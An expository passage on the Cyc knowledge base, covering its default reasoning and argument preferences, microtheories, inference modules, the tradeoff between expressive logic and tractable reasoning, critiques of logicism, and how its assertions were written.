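A statement p is true if there is a valid argument a for it and every argument b against it is either invalid or less preferable than a. An argument is invalid if it rests on a false assumption. "True" here means "accepted for now", since a new assertion can supply a new argument and change the result. The variables p and a can range over statements and arguments only because CycL treats both as things.

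Now take Tweety the penguin:

isa(Tweety, Penguin)

isa(x, Penguin) ⊃ isa(x, Bird)

isa(x, Penguin) ∧ ¬ab2(x) ⊃ ¬flies(x)

One argument says that Tweety flies because she is a penguin, and so a bird, and the rule about birds applies if we assume ¬ab1(Tweety). A shorter argument concludes that she doesn't fly because she is a penguin and we assume ¬ab2(Tweety). The two assumptions can't both be true, but nothing shows which is false, so Cyc can't reject either argument as invalid. Its conclusion therefore depends on which argument counts as "preferred".

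The knowledge base contains a rule that prefers arguments from a more specific class, the same principle as inferential distance. Penguins are a kind of bird, so the argument from "penguin" is preferable to the one from "bird". When p is ¬flies(Tweety), every condition of the axiom holds and Cyc accepts p. The axiom doesn't let Cyc conclude flies(Tweety), because there is a valid and preferable argument against it.

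If the writers had made the penguin rule strict by leaving out ab2, they would not have needed a preference. The facts would then imply that Tweety is an abnormal bird, so the argument that Tweety flies would be invalid.

An argument that uses both assumptions could derive that Tweety flies and that she doesn't, and from this contradiction it could derive anything, even that barns have heads. But one of the assumptions must be false, so the argument is invalid. Conflicts between defaults therefore don't make arbitrary conclusions valid elsewhere in the knowledge base. The axiom doesn't protect against contradictions between two strict assertions, because they have no assumptions to reject.

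Because a default in Cyc is an ordinary logical statement with one extra condition, it also works backwards, unlike Reiter's default rules. Given the default that birds fly, if all we know about Pip is that Pip doesn't fly, and we assume that Pip is not abnormal, it follows that Pip isn't a bird, which is a reasonable guess. But given the default that people are right-handed and a record stating only that M. Keller is not, the same reasoning implies that M. Keller isn't a person. This is a bad guess, since nearly everyone whose handedness is recorded is a person. Cyc's writers have to block such conclusions by adding further knowledge, for example that handedness is something people have.

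### Which arguments to prefer

The axiom deliberately leaves "preferred" undefined. Guha (1990) explained in *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc* that the best answers to questions such as when to prefer one default to another were likely to change now and then. He therefore put those answers into the knowledge base as assertions, which people could revise, and kept the logic simple and, he hoped, fixed.

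The Nixon diamond shows the benefit. Cyc finds an argument that Nixon is a pacifist and another that he isn't, ranks neither above the other, and so cautiously accepts neither conclusion. Someone who decides that religion is a better guide than party on questions of war can add that preference and get a definite answer without changing the logic.

Besides specificity, the published criteria included causality, which favors arguments that follow causes forward to their effects. This criterion deals with the Yale shooting problem, in which a gun is loaded and, after a wait, fired at Fred. One argument goes forward from the loading, through the wait, to the shot and Fred's death. The other starts from the assumption that Fred stays alive and works backward to the conclusion that the gun somehow became unloaded. Cyc should prefer the first because it follows causes to their effects, and most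 people would give the same reason.

Lenat and Marcus later listed more of these rules of thumb. Recent arguments are better than stale ones, short ones better than long ones, and an expert's better than a novice's. A constructive argument, which identifies the thing it is about, is better than a nonconstructive one. (If a building holds 367 people, at least two of them share a birthday, but that argument doesn't tell you which two.)

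Each of these preferences is sensible, but they will often conflict. For example, a novice's argument may be recent and an expert's twenty years old. Somebody then has to write a further preference that tells Cyc which one to follow. Doyle had expected this of any database that combined the knowledge of several experts. The preference for short arguments also brings back the trouble that early inheritance systems had with shortest paths, so length should count only when specificity and causality don't settle the matter. Guha's design did not remove these difficulties, but it put them where ontologists, as Cyc calls the people who write its assertions, could see and edit them.

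### Five truth values

Cyc records the outcome for each statement as one of five truth values. A "monotonic" value is one that no new information will overturn.

| Truth value | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonically true | The statement has no exceptions | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Default true | The best argument supports it | Tweety flies, if we know only that she is a bird |
| Unknown | There is no argument either way, or none is preferable | Nixon is a pacifist |
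| Default false | The best argument is against it | Tweety flies, once we know that she is a penguin |
| Monotonically false | Its denial has no exceptions | 2 + 3 = 6 |

A conclusion can be no firmer than its weakest premise, so an argument that uses even one default yields a default conclusion.

Almost all of Cyc's assertions can have exceptions, so handling them could not be left until the main logic worked. Lenat and Marcus suggest a few things that may have none, such as the spelling of "misspell", the sum of two integers, and the rules of chess. They immediately qualify the chess example, because the game gained a new rule about draws in 2014.

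### What does Fred speak at home?

Lenat and Marcus demonstrate the whole method with the question of which language Fred, a Spaniard living in Vitoria in the Basque Country, mainly speaks. Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but they suppose for the example that most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque.

Cyc finds one argument that Fred speaks Spanish at home, because he is a Spaniard, and another that he speaks Basque, because he lives in Vitoria. The two conflict because of a further assertion that a person normally has only one main language at home. Cyc prefers the argument from Vitoria because it is more specific, and answers "Basque". It also prefers that argument to a weak, very general one that Fred doesn't speak Basque at home because comparatively few people speak it.

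"Penguin" is more specific than "bird" because every penguin is a bird, but not every resident of Vitoria is a Spaniard. If the knowledge base records only that Fred belongs to both groups, neither argument about him is more specific, as in Nixon's case. To treat residents of Vitoria as the more specific group, Cyc needs another default, that people who live in Vitoria are normally Spaniards, which a person would hardly notice using.

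Cyc's answer also depends on its premises. Most households in Vitoria speak mainly Spanish, so the example's conclusion about Fred is wrong. But Cyc can print the steps of each argument and the source of every assertion in it, so a reader who knows the city can find the faulty premise and correct it. Cyc's answer about Fred would then change without any change to the rule about Spaniards.

As in the early networks, exceptions can have their own exceptions. In another of Lenat and Marcus's examples, teachers are typically sedentary, but gym teachers are not. A particular gym teacher may be an exception to that, and an illness can change the answer again.

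### Microtheories

Some exceptions apply to many assertions at once, rather than to particular birds or teachers. For example, you can usually see other people's noses, but not in total darkness. Thousands of other assertions about what people can see also fail in the dark, and it would be absurd to list darkness as an exception to each.

Cyc's writers had at first tried to make every assertion independent of its circumstances and put them all into one common pool. That meant writing out the circumstances every time. McCarthy's *Notes on contexts (for CYC)* (1990) show what this costs even for a simple fact about toy blocks. If one block is above a second and the second is above a third, then the first is above the third:

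∀x ∀y ∀z (above(x, y) ∧ above(y, z) → above(x, z))

But blocks move, so strictly the rule has to mention the situation s in which each block is above another:

∀s ∀x ∀y ∀z (holds(above(x, y), s) ∧ holds(above(y, z), s) → holds(above(x, z), s))

A fact that also depends on a place, a culture or somebody's opinion would need still more variables. McCarthy wanted to write facts in a short form and let a context supply the omitted details.

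Cyc's contexts are called microtheories. *Microtheory*, a glossary entry from Cycorp, the company that continued the project, defines one as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. The assumptions act as extra conditions on every assertion in the group but are written only once, so assertions in a microtheory for 2023 don't each have to begin with "In the year 2023". The rule about noses belongs to a microtheory with the assumptions that there is enough light and that the people in it are sighted, more or less healthy and sane, and not babies.

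Most shared assumptions are never written down. Lenat and Marcus give the example of two assertions about a car accident. Both assume the same date and place, but also the same hair colour for the drivers and the same position for every blade of grass at the scene, details no one will ever need to state.

A microtheory is itself a thing with a name, so CycL can make assertions about it. The basic one uses the relation ist, short for "is true in":

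ist(c, p)

This means that the statement p is true in the context c. Take the assertion that unsupported objects fall, which belongs to an everyday theory of physics:

ist(NaivePhysics, ∀x (¬supported(x) ⊃ falls(x)))

The theory assumes that its objects are near the ground and denser than air. Now suppose a program working in a microtheory about spaceflight wants to use the rule. It can't simply copy it, because a spanner that an astronaut lets go of in orbit floats beside her. Cyc's solution is to import the rule together with any assumptions that the two contexts don't share:

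ist(Spaceflight, ∀x (nearGround(x) ∧ denserThanAir(x) ∧ ¬supported(x) ⊃ falls(x)))

The imported rule still applies to a spanner that someone drops on the launch pad. In orbit its first condition is false, so nothing follows about the astronaut's spanner. (A physicist would object that the spanner is falling after all, along with the space station. That is another reason to keep the everyday theory separate from the physicist's.)

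Contexts can also differ in how much detail their predicates include. In one early example for Cyc, a man is happy at his graduation. The loosest context represents this as happy(Fred). A more precise context uses happy(Fred, FredsGraduation), and the most precise one specifies that he is happy about becoming a graduate. Rules for importing a statement from a loose context into a precise one have to fill in the missing argument.

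Moving assertions one at a time would be slow, so microtheories also inherit from one another, much as classes do. In Lenat and Marcus's example, the context of Canadian professional hockey is a specialization of the contexts for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period after 1900 and the real world. By default, everything that is true in those contexts is also true in the hockey context that specializes them.

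The facts a program needs are often in different microtheories. Suppose one context says that the lakes are frozen in a certain January, and another says that people in Sweden skate on frozen lakes. A program can conclude that people are skating only in a context that specializes both, such as Sweden during that January. Cyc's IntersectContexts function creates these combinations when they are needed, so the ontologists don't have to create and name every one in advance. Even so, Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023.

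### Keeping contradictions apart

In its Star Wars context Cyc can name several Jedi, while in its real-world context there are none. In a common pool these two assertions would contradict each other. With ist they don't:

ist(StarWars, ∃x Jedi(x))

ist(RealWorld, ¬∃x Jedi(x))

Two contradictory statements can both be true in different microtheories, just as Anna can believe that it is raining while Björn believes that it isn't. Cyc also uses microtheories for people's beliefs, for fiction, and for a young child's ideas about the physical world.

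As a result, Lenat's team stopped looking for a single correct account of time, causes or substances, something philosophers had not agreed on in millennia. Instead, they wrote several accounts that each covered common cases. Keeping accounts separate can be useful even when they don't contradict each other. For example, tree growth is easiest to describe in years and photosynthesis in hours, so a rule that suits one is clumsy for the other.

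A tool alerted ontologists when a new assertion conflicted with an existing one. This apparent contradiction could be useful, because they usually resolved it by working out the context in which each assertion held. For example, "The king of Sweden is Gustaf VI Adolf" and "The king of Sweden is Carl XVI Gustaf" are both correct, the first in a context before September 1973 and the second in a context after it.

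In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (1997) examined how Lenat and Guha dealt with four old problems, including how to reason from an inconsistent set of beliefs, and called their solutions "disappointingly weak". Microtheories leave part of the inconsistency problem open. They work when someone has noticed a conflict and can say which circumstances each side belongs to. If two strict assertions in the same microtheory conflict and nobody notices, any conclusion follows from them. A microtheory can also inherit conflicting assertions from two others that were meant to keep them apart. For example, a microtheory about a Star Wars convention would draw on both the film and the real world, and someone would have to decide which assertions it takes from each so that the program doesn't infer that real Jedi are attending.

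### Finding the right microtheory

Anyone entering an assertion into Cyc must decide which microtheory it belongs in, as well as whether it is true. If the microtheory is too narrow, programs working in other contexts won't find the assertion. If it is too broad, the assertion will appear in contexts where its assumptions are false. According to Cycorp, each assertion belongs to exactly one microtheory, so a sentence that holds in two unrelated contexts needs two assertions. Anyone asking Cyc a question must also choose a context for it.

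Jordi Conesa and colleagues, who studied the research version of Cyc from outside, reported in 2010 that choosing the right microtheory could easily take several minutes, even for a trained ontologist who knew the system well. At three minutes per assertion, choosing microtheories for a million assertions would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work. The actual time was lower to the extent that writers could enter many assertions on one topic in a row. The hierarchy was little help because every microtheory in that version was directly under the most general one, BaseKB, even if it was also several levels below it. For instance, the microtheory for clothing was directly under BaseKB as well as under the one for artefacts.

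By the late 1990s, when Cyc had thousands of contexts, Lenat already considered the context design of 1989 to 1991 inadequate. It took too much work to spell out each context's assumptions, to place every assertion and question in the right context, and to import assertions from other contexts in all but trivial cases. He proposed describing a context by its position along twelve largely independent dimensions, among them time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. "Ronald Reagan is president" would hold in the region where the time is 1985 and the place is the United States, and a program could work out whether a question fell inside that region.

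A program can check whether a rule applies at a given time and place by comparing dates and maps, but it can't compare cultures or topics this way. To decide whether the rule that people take off their shoes indoors covers a Swedish family living in Texas, it needs more common-sense knowledge, which someone also has to write and put in the right context.

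## How Cyc draws conclusions, and what expressive language costs

Even when a knowledge base contains everything needed to answer a question, a program still has to find the few relevant assertions among millions. Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with a sentence about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Asked whether that person is smiling, most of us would say yes, even though the sentence doesn't mention a smile.

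### The parent's smile

With p for the person, d for the daughter and e for the event, the situation in logic is:

Person(p) ∧ daughter(p, d) ∧ sees(p, e) ∧ firstStep(e, d)

Here daughter(p, d) means that d is a daughter of p, and firstStep(e, d) is short for "d walks in e and in no earlier event". The program also needs six rules. Lenat and Marcus wrote only the first in logic, so the other formulas below are simplified translations of their English wording.

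| Rule | In English | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | People love their children | Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y) |
| A2 | It makes you happy to learn that someone you love has achieved something important | loves(x, y) ∧ achievement(z, y) ∧ knowsAbout(x, z) → happyAbout(x, z) |
| A3 | People smile when something makes them happy | happyAbout(x, z) → smilesDuring(x, z) |
| A4 | A person's first step is an important achievement | firstStep(z, y) → achievement(z, y) |
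| A5 | Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what | sees(x, z) → knowsAbout(x, z) |
| A6 | A person's daughter is one of their children | daughter(x, y) → parent(x, y) |

The program then assumes the opposite of what it is trying to show, and looks for a contradiction:

¬smilesDuring(p, e)

The program combines statements by a method called resolution. Suppose "A or B" and "not A, or C" are both true. If A is false, B must be true, and if A is true, C must be true, so "B or C" is true either way. Rules fit this pattern because "if A, then C" means the same as "not A, or C". When the statements contain variables, the program must first find values that make the two occurrences of A match, which is called unification.

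For example, A6 concludes parent(x, y) and A1 requires it. Combining them gives the new rule that people love their daughters. Lenat and Marcus give this step and the next one, and mention about half a dozen more. One way to complete the argument is:

| The program combines | Result |
|---|---|
| A6 and A1 | Person(x) ∧ daughter(x, y) → loves(x, y) |
| That rule and the situation | loves(p, d) |
| A4 and the situation | achievement(e, d) |
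| A5 and the situation | knowsAbout(p, e) |
| A2 and the last three results | happyAbout(p, e) |
| A3 and the last result | smilesDuring(p, e) |
| The last result and the assumption | A contradiction |

If the situation and the rules are correct, the assumption must be false, so the parent is smiling. Most of the rules are only defaults, so this is an argument, not a proof. Under the argumentation axiom, Cyc still has to weigh it against any argument that the parent isn't smiling.

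The assumption gives the search a place to start, even though the program derived the smile before using it. If the parent isn't smiling, then by A3 the parent isn't happy about the event, so by A2 one of three things must be false, and so on back to the facts. Working forward from everything in Cyc's knowledge base would be hopeless. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps trillions of trillions. Most would be of no use unless someone asked for them, such as the number of thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, which Cyc can work out on request.

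Working backward has its own difficulty, because people also smile at jokes, for photographs and out of politeness. If any of ten rules could supply each step of a seven-step argument, there would be ten million lines of reasoning to try.

The chance that an argument contains an error also grows with its length. If ten independent steps each hold 95 per cent of the time, all ten hold together only about 60 per cent of the time. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. At 95 per cent per step, all hundred would hold less than 1 per cent of the time. To keep the figure at 60 per cent, each step would have to hold about 99.5 per cent of the time, so a long argument is useful only if most of its steps are definitions, calculations or very safe rules. However, the conclusion may still be true when a step fails, as when a parent who feels no pride is smiling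 at the camera.

### Expressive, complete and fast

A reasoning program is complete if it can find everything that follows from its knowledge base. Ideally, such a program would be complete, work quickly and accept anything people want to write down. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, explained why no program can do all three.

Predicate logic is undecidable, meaning no program can correctly determine in every case whether a statement follows from a set of premises. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this independently in 1936. Turing's proof uses the fact that logical formulas can describe each step a computer takes. A program that could always determine what follows from such a description could also determine whether any given computation will ever stop, and Turing had already shown that no program can do this.

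As with Reiter's consistency checks, a search may never end if there is nothing to find. For example, given the rule that anyone with a Swedish mother is Swedish, a program asked whether Anna is Swedish looks for evidence that her mother is Swedish, then her mother's mother, and can go on forever. A programmer can add a check for this particular loop, but no check catches every endless search. The problem is worse in higher-order logic, which CycL draws on. Under its standard interpretation, no proof method is complete, so some true consequences have no proof to find.

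Removing the quantifiers makes the question decidable but leaves it co-NP-complete. No algorithm can then answer it in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

Levesque and Brachman considered two obvious remedies. Faster computers and better search techniques help, but they don't guarantee an answer by any particular time. A time limit guarantees an answer, "but not the one we wanted". If a program stops after a minute and reports "unknown", its answers depend on its speed and the order in which it tried things, as well as on what is in the knowledge base. That may suit a mathematician who can come back in a month and redirect the search, but not a robot that has to determine whether it is raining before it can do anything else. Writing the knowledge in English wouldn't help either if English can express at least as much as logic.

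The remaining option is to restrict what people can write. An ordinary database is an extreme case. If a table lists two computer science courses, 248 and 373, and we assume that it is complete, a program can find the number of courses by counting rows. Suppose instead that 148 and 149 are the only other candidates, that at least one of them is a computer science course, and that 373 is the only computer science course with an odd number. Then 148 must be the third course, and there are three in all. An ordinary database can't store the fact that at least one of 148 and 149 is a computer science course, and a program that only counts rows couldn't use it.

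Levesque and Brachman concluded that logic is powerful largely because it lets a writer leave details open, such as which of two courses is meant or who somebody's cousin is. This makes more work for the program, which may have to reason through each possibility.

### The cost of one operator

A small change to a language can be enough to make reasoning hard. Levesque and Brachman demonstrated this with a simple frame language, FL, which has four ways of building descriptions:

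- (AND s t) describes the things that fit both s and t.
- (ALL r t) describes the things all of whose r's are t.
- (SOME r) describes the things that have at least one r.
- (RESTR r t) narrows a relation to those r's that are t.

With RESTR, a writer can describe a person whose male friends are all doctors:

(AND person (ALL (RESTR friend male) doctor))

Without RESTR, the writer can only describe a person whose friends are all doctors. Levesque and Brachman used the name FL⁻ for the language without RESTR. They asked how long a program needs to decide whether one description subsumes another, meaning that everything that fits the second must also fit the first.

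In FL⁻, checking whether one description is wider than another takes at most time proportional to the square of their length. The program first flattens nested ANDs and merges statements about the same relation, so that "all friends are doctors" and "all friends have a specialty" become one statement. Then, for each part of the wider description, it looks for a part of the narrower one that implies it.

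RESTR breaks this method because several parts can together imply something that none of them implies alone. Here is a small example:

(ALL (RESTR friend (SOME child)) doctor)

(ALL (RESTR friend (ALL child teacher)) doctor)

The first line means that all friends who have children are doctors. The second means that all friends whose children are all teachers are doctors. Together they imply that every friend is a doctor. The first line covers friends with children, and the second covers friends without children, since they have no child who isn't a teacher. A program has to consider both cases to reach this conclusion, and longer descriptions can multiply the cases.

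Levesque and Brachman proved that subsumption in FL is co-NP-hard. They showed how to translate formulas without quantifiers into FL descriptions, so that one formula implies another exactly when the first formula's description falls under the second's. A polynomial-time algorithm for subsumption in FL would therefore give one for implication between such formulas, which exists only if P equals NP. FL's syntax doesn't suggest this difficulty, since it has neither "or" nor "not".

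### What a restricted language leaves out

Levesque and Brachman went on to recommend that general-purpose systems leave out any construction that makes reasoning too slow in the worst case. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that such systems would no longer be general-purpose. They had worked with NIKL, a descendant of KL-ONE, the system that led to description logics, and they listed everyday concepts that its restricted language could not define:

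| Concept | Definition | What the language lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Legally employable in the United States | Of working age, and a citizen or a legal immigrant | "Or" |
| Unemployed person | A person who is not employed | "Not" |
| At risk of infection | In contact with someone who is infected or at risk of infection | Definitions that refer to themselves |
| Eldest in a group | A member older than every other member | Comparison across a group |

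A user can still enter "unemployed person" as a primitive, a concept with a name but no full definition. But then the program can't infer from the facts that someone is unemployed, so somebody has to put people in the category by hand. Restricting the language was meant to let the program place concepts quickly and reliably, but it has less to place when many of them are primitives.

NIKL did let users declare that two concepts exclude each other and together cover a third. Doyle and Patil tried to define "unhappy" as the part of "emotional state" that "happy" leaves over. But the program ignored these declarations when it compared definitions, so it found no difference between "unhappy" and "emotional state" and merged them. Users who needed such concepts had to write their own code outside the system, with no guarantee that it would run fast.

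Doyle and Patil also rejected worst-case time as the measure of a system. Whatever response time a designer guarantees, some task will need a faster answer, and in a very large knowledge base even a response time proportional to its size may be too long. They proposed judging each inference by whether its benefit justified the resources it would use in the circumstances, and accepting that a program would sometimes miss a consequence.

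They questioned whether a guarantee of speed is worth the concepts it rules out, though they did not dispute the theorem about FL. Their list makes a good case that it usually isn't, at least for a system meant to hold common sense. Description logic later became more expressive too. OWL has both "or" and "not", so it can define the first two concepts in the table. Its designers accepted that this made reasoning NP-hard, but they kept the requirement that a program can always reach an answer.

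### Cyc's two levels

Cyc's designers kept the expressive language but gave up on using one reasoning method for all of it. Lenat and Marcus describe the original assumption of a single representation for all knowledge as a trap. It led the team to look for a fast, general way to reason in higher-order logic, which probably doesn't exist.

Cyc represents knowledge at two levels. At the epistemological level, ontologists write what is true in CycL, without worrying about how a program will use it. At the heuristic level, Cyc stores the same knowledge again in forms that make particular kinds of reasoning fast. A translator converts new assertions into these forms and passes questions in CycL to the heuristic level. Programmers can therefore add or replace a fast method without rewriting any assertions.

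Transitive relations are one example. Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, and further links lead through North America, the Earth and the Solar System to the Milky Way. A theorem prover would have to combine six assertions to establish that Austin is in the Milky Way. One of Cyc's modules stores the closure of the relation in advance, which is every pair of places that the chain connects. These seven places form 21 pairs, and the module only has to look one up. The lookup also shows immediately when no chain exists, which is the case where an ordinary search takes longest. But Cyc uses more memory this way and has to update the stored pairs when someone changes a link.

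Other special forms replace whole families of rules. The schema called transfersThrough covers cases in which a property passes from one thing to another along a relation. Children normally have a parent's last name, for instance:

∀x ∀y ∀z (child(x, y) ∧ lastName(x, z) → lastName(y, z))

This means that if x has y as a child and x's last name is z, then y's last name is z, by default. Many rules have this form and differ only in the two relations. Cyc can store the names of the relations and apply them with a single procedure written for all such rules, so it never has to match the full formula against everything else in its knowledge base.

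Cyc had 20 of these reasoning modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Some are quite general, such as one that solves systems of linear equations. Others do a single job, such as applying the quadratic formula or balancing a chemical equation. The fastest module that can make progress on a question works on it first, and then all the modules can try what remains. Each module estimates how long it will need. Cyc doesn't call modules that would take too long, and it interrupts any that exceed their estimate.

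New modules often come from new applications. If Cyc gives the right answers but takes too long, its developers show the chain of reasoning to people who do the same task quickly and ask how they avoid all those steps. The module for chemical equations, which has its own notation, came about this way.

### The theorem prover that never finished

In principle, Cyc could fall back on a general theorem prover when all these modules failed. Lenat wrote in a footnote to the 2023 paper that the prover had been useless. It had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and records going back decades showed the same pattern. His team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect he reported was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

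Cyc is therefore incomplete in practice as well as in theory. The resolution argument about the smiling parent justifies the conclusion, but Cyc now has to find such arguments through its modules. An assertion can be true, correctly written and in the right microtheory, but not help answer a question because no module can use it in the way required. The claim that Cyc reasons in higher-order logic in real time needs the same qualification, because Cyc can store almost any statement but can use it only as far as its modules allow.

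Incompleteness matters more in Cyc than it would in a system without defaults. Levesque and Brachman thought a wrong "unknown" was much less serious than a "yes" where the answer should be "no". In ordinary logic, a program that misses a proof can only make the mistake of answering "unknown". But Cyc accepts a default conclusion when it finds no equal or better argument against it. If it misses such an argument, it can answer "yes" when, by its own assertions, the answer is "no".

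Switching off the prover didn't cause this problem, because a program that always runs out of time finds no counterarguments either.

### Is everyday reasoning deduction?

Drew McDermott worked on logical accounts of common sense for years before he turned against them in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He criticized the view, which he associated with Hayes's proposal among others, that researchers should write down what people know before they write programs to use it. Logic suits this plan because the meaning of a logical statement determines what can be deduced from it, whatever program does the deducing. But the plan is promising only if much of everyday reasoning is deduction, and McDermott had concluded that it isn't.

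One of his examples is inferring why a soda cup is empty. We might suppose that somebody drank the soda, but this doesn't follow from the facts, since the cup could have been knocked over. If someone added a default rule that empty cups have normally been drunk from, the inference would look like deduction, but the rule's writer would already have decided which explanation is best.

McDermott also considered the defence that a second set of statements, a "meta-theory", could specify which deductions the program should make. He objected that if such a theory can do anything at all, writing it is just programming.

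Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott hadn't gone far enough. They took up his question of whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. The answer depends on whether the wire will bend, whether it fits through the hole and whether the keys will slip off. Logic can check an argument about this once somebody has it, but provides no way to find the argument or choose between possible next steps. They suggested using a three-dimensional model to work out whether the wire fits through the hole. McDermott had worried that special representations would require storing each fact twice. Bobrow and Stefik answered that a program could produce the second version from the first and keep the two consistent, which is essentially what Cyc does with its two levels.

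Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning isn't deductive. He saw reasoning as something an agent does, so each inference should be worth making. Of two people with the same beliefs, one can be competent and the other useless because they care about different things. The philosopher Harman (1984) had already pointed out that logical principles don't tell us what to infer. Someone who sees that an absurd conclusion follows from their beliefs may do better to give up one of those beliefs than to accept the conclusion. And nobody should fill their mind with trivial facts, such as that 10,001 plus 1 is 10,002 and 10,002 plus 1 is 10,003, merely because they follow.

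Carl Hewitt objected to deduction on different grounds. In Hewitt (1986), *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, he argued that deduction works well inside a "microtheory", a small, consistent model of some system, but can't settle disputes between microtheories. If one implies that a nuclear power plant is safe and another implies that it isn't, people have to debate and negotiate. Cyc also calls its contexts microtheories, and its rules for preferring one argument to another are meant to settle some of these disputes inside the program.

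John McCarthy defended logic in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He granted that the inference about the soda cup involves more than deduction, but held that deduction is an essential part of it. He also thought that once people have settled on a simplified model of a situation, they do something close to proving that a plan will work. He predicted that anyone who invented a rival notation for general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. But he admitted that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of how it would be used, because no formalism was general enough.

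The critics disagreed about whether to keep trying. Doyle thought it still made sense to write knowledge down first, as long as it included preferences and plans as well as facts. Bobrow and Stefik compared this to doing science from an armchair. In their experience, an expert notices what is missing only after watching a program go wrong, so they recommended writing some knowledge, testing it and then writing more. Cyc's ontologists wrote most of their assertions without a particular use in mind. But its developers had to watch Cyc take too long over real problems before they discovered many of the shortcuts that made those assertions usable.

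## How Cyc's contents were written, and at what cost

Lenat's team first looked for common sense in a one-volume desk encyclopedia. Lenat and colleagues published a plan in 1985 to choose about 400 of its articles, as different from one another as possible, and carefully encode their contents in frames. Ten to fifty lightly trained people would then add the other 30,000 or so articles by copying the most similar finished entry and editing the copy. Someone adding Britannia metal, for example, would copy the pewter entry and change whatever was different.

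### What encyclopedias leave out

The first article the team tried was about coke, a hard, grey, porous fuel made by heating bituminous coal without air and used to extract metals from ore. Even these stated facts took work. Coke is hard compared with other solid fuels but not compared with steel, so the team needed a slot for hardness relative to a class of things. Another article said that grebes have small wings, and the team found six things this could mean, such as that the wings are short in centimetres or shorter than other water birds' wings. The writer meant that grebes' wings are smaller in proportion to their bodies than those of typical water birds.

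Lenat and colleagues then turned to the facts that the article didn't state. For example, half a lump of coke is still coke. Fuels store energy so that people can release it at another time or place. Nobody would turn coal into coke unless the coke was worth more than the coal. They hadn't expected so much of this knowledge to concern economics and human motives. They also noticed that most of what a reader needs to know about coke is about something more general, such as fuels.

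The team therefore moved each fact up to the most general frame for which it held. The frame for irrigation began with a long description of how people irrigate. They moved nearly all of it up to the frame for transporting, which left irrigation with a few details such as pipes, ditches and pumps. Frames for rain and evaporation then took little extra work, because both are also ways of transporting water.

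Stories required more knowledge. McCarthy had suggested the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." The reader assumes that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To assume this, the reader has to know that people react only to events they are aware of, and that news about famous people travels, especially to their rivals. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, we wouldn't expect Wellington to find out. The team then asked why people pass on news at all, and ended up writing a hierarchy of human goals.

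In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one new frame for every ten articles. For example, the frames written for the article on lions would already cover nearly all the common sense needed for the one on panthers.

By 1990 the team had stopped trying to record what encyclopedias state and was concentrating on what their readers must already know. Lenat later described this as automating "the white space in documents". According to Lenat and Marcus, by 2023 almost all the assertions people had written for Cyc were general rules of thumb, and Cyc got most particular facts from databases or the web.

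### From a sentence to an assertion

Texts remained useful as a way to find these rules. Cyc's ontologists took random passages and looked for places where the writer had relied on readers to settle an ambiguity. Suppose a passage says that a vet examined two lame horses and bandaged a leg on each. We assume that the vet bandaged two legs, because we know that different horses don't share a leg. In logic, this becomes:

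∀x ∀y ∀z (Horse(x) ∧ Horse(y) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ Leg(z) ∧ partOf(z, x) → ¬partOf(z, y))

An ontologist might first write that if x and y are different horses and the leg z is part of x, then z isn't part of y. Entering this version would mean writing others for cows and chairs, so the ontologist next generalizes the assertion as far as possible while keeping it true by default. Cyc's developers built a tool that helps the ontologist move up the hierarchy from "horse" towards "physical object" and from "leg" towards "physical part".

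Lenat and Marcus would generalize only as far as "different physical objects don't share physical parts". A rule that also covered other attributes would be too broad, since different objects often share an owner, a price or a country of origin.

Taken literally, though, even their version is too general. A horse and its leg are different physical objects, and the hoof is part of both. The same is true of anything whose parts have parts, so these cases are far too common to treat as exceptions. The rule needs a further condition, that neither object is part of the other:

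∀x ∀y ∀z (PhysicalObject(x) ∧ PhysicalObject(y) ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ¬partOf(x, y) ∧ ¬partOf(y, x) ∧ partOf(z, x) → ¬partOf(z, y))

A default can tolerate the remaining exceptions, such as semi-detached houses with a common wall. Lenat and Marcus may have taken the extra condition for granted. But an ontologist who moves up the hierarchy from horses to objects won't discover that condition without thinking of a case such as a hoof.

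The ontologist then runs the tool that flags conflicts with existing assertions. If a colleague has already recorded that two particular houses share a wall, the ontologist can mark it as an exception. Finally, the ontologist chooses a microtheory, which for this rule should be very broad. Games and language software later sped up parts of the process, but in 2023 a person still checked that every assertion was true by default, general enough and in the right microtheory.

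Cycorp's experiments with larger teams mostly lowered total output, which Lenat and Marcus attributed to a lack of coherence and longer chains of reporting. The 1985 plan had depended on a large group of lightly trained people, and Lenat and colleagues warned at the time that continued failure to use such a group well could be fatal to the project.

### One rule for a hundred million

The rule that Cyc's writers added to the Linnaean classification, that two groups of living things have no members in common unless one falls under the other, spared them about a hundred million statements. A taxon is a named group in that classification, such as a species or a family. With under(a, b) for "a chain of links leads from a up to b", the rule is:

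∀a ∀b (Taxon(a) ∧ Taxon(b) ∧ a ≠ b ∧ ¬under(a, b) ∧ ¬under(b, a) → disjoint(a, b))

Lenat and Marcus use this rule to explain how Cyc can tell that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. Listing every such fact separately would take more than 10²⁰ entries. With the rule, the writers need roughly one entry per taxon, linking each group to the next wider one.

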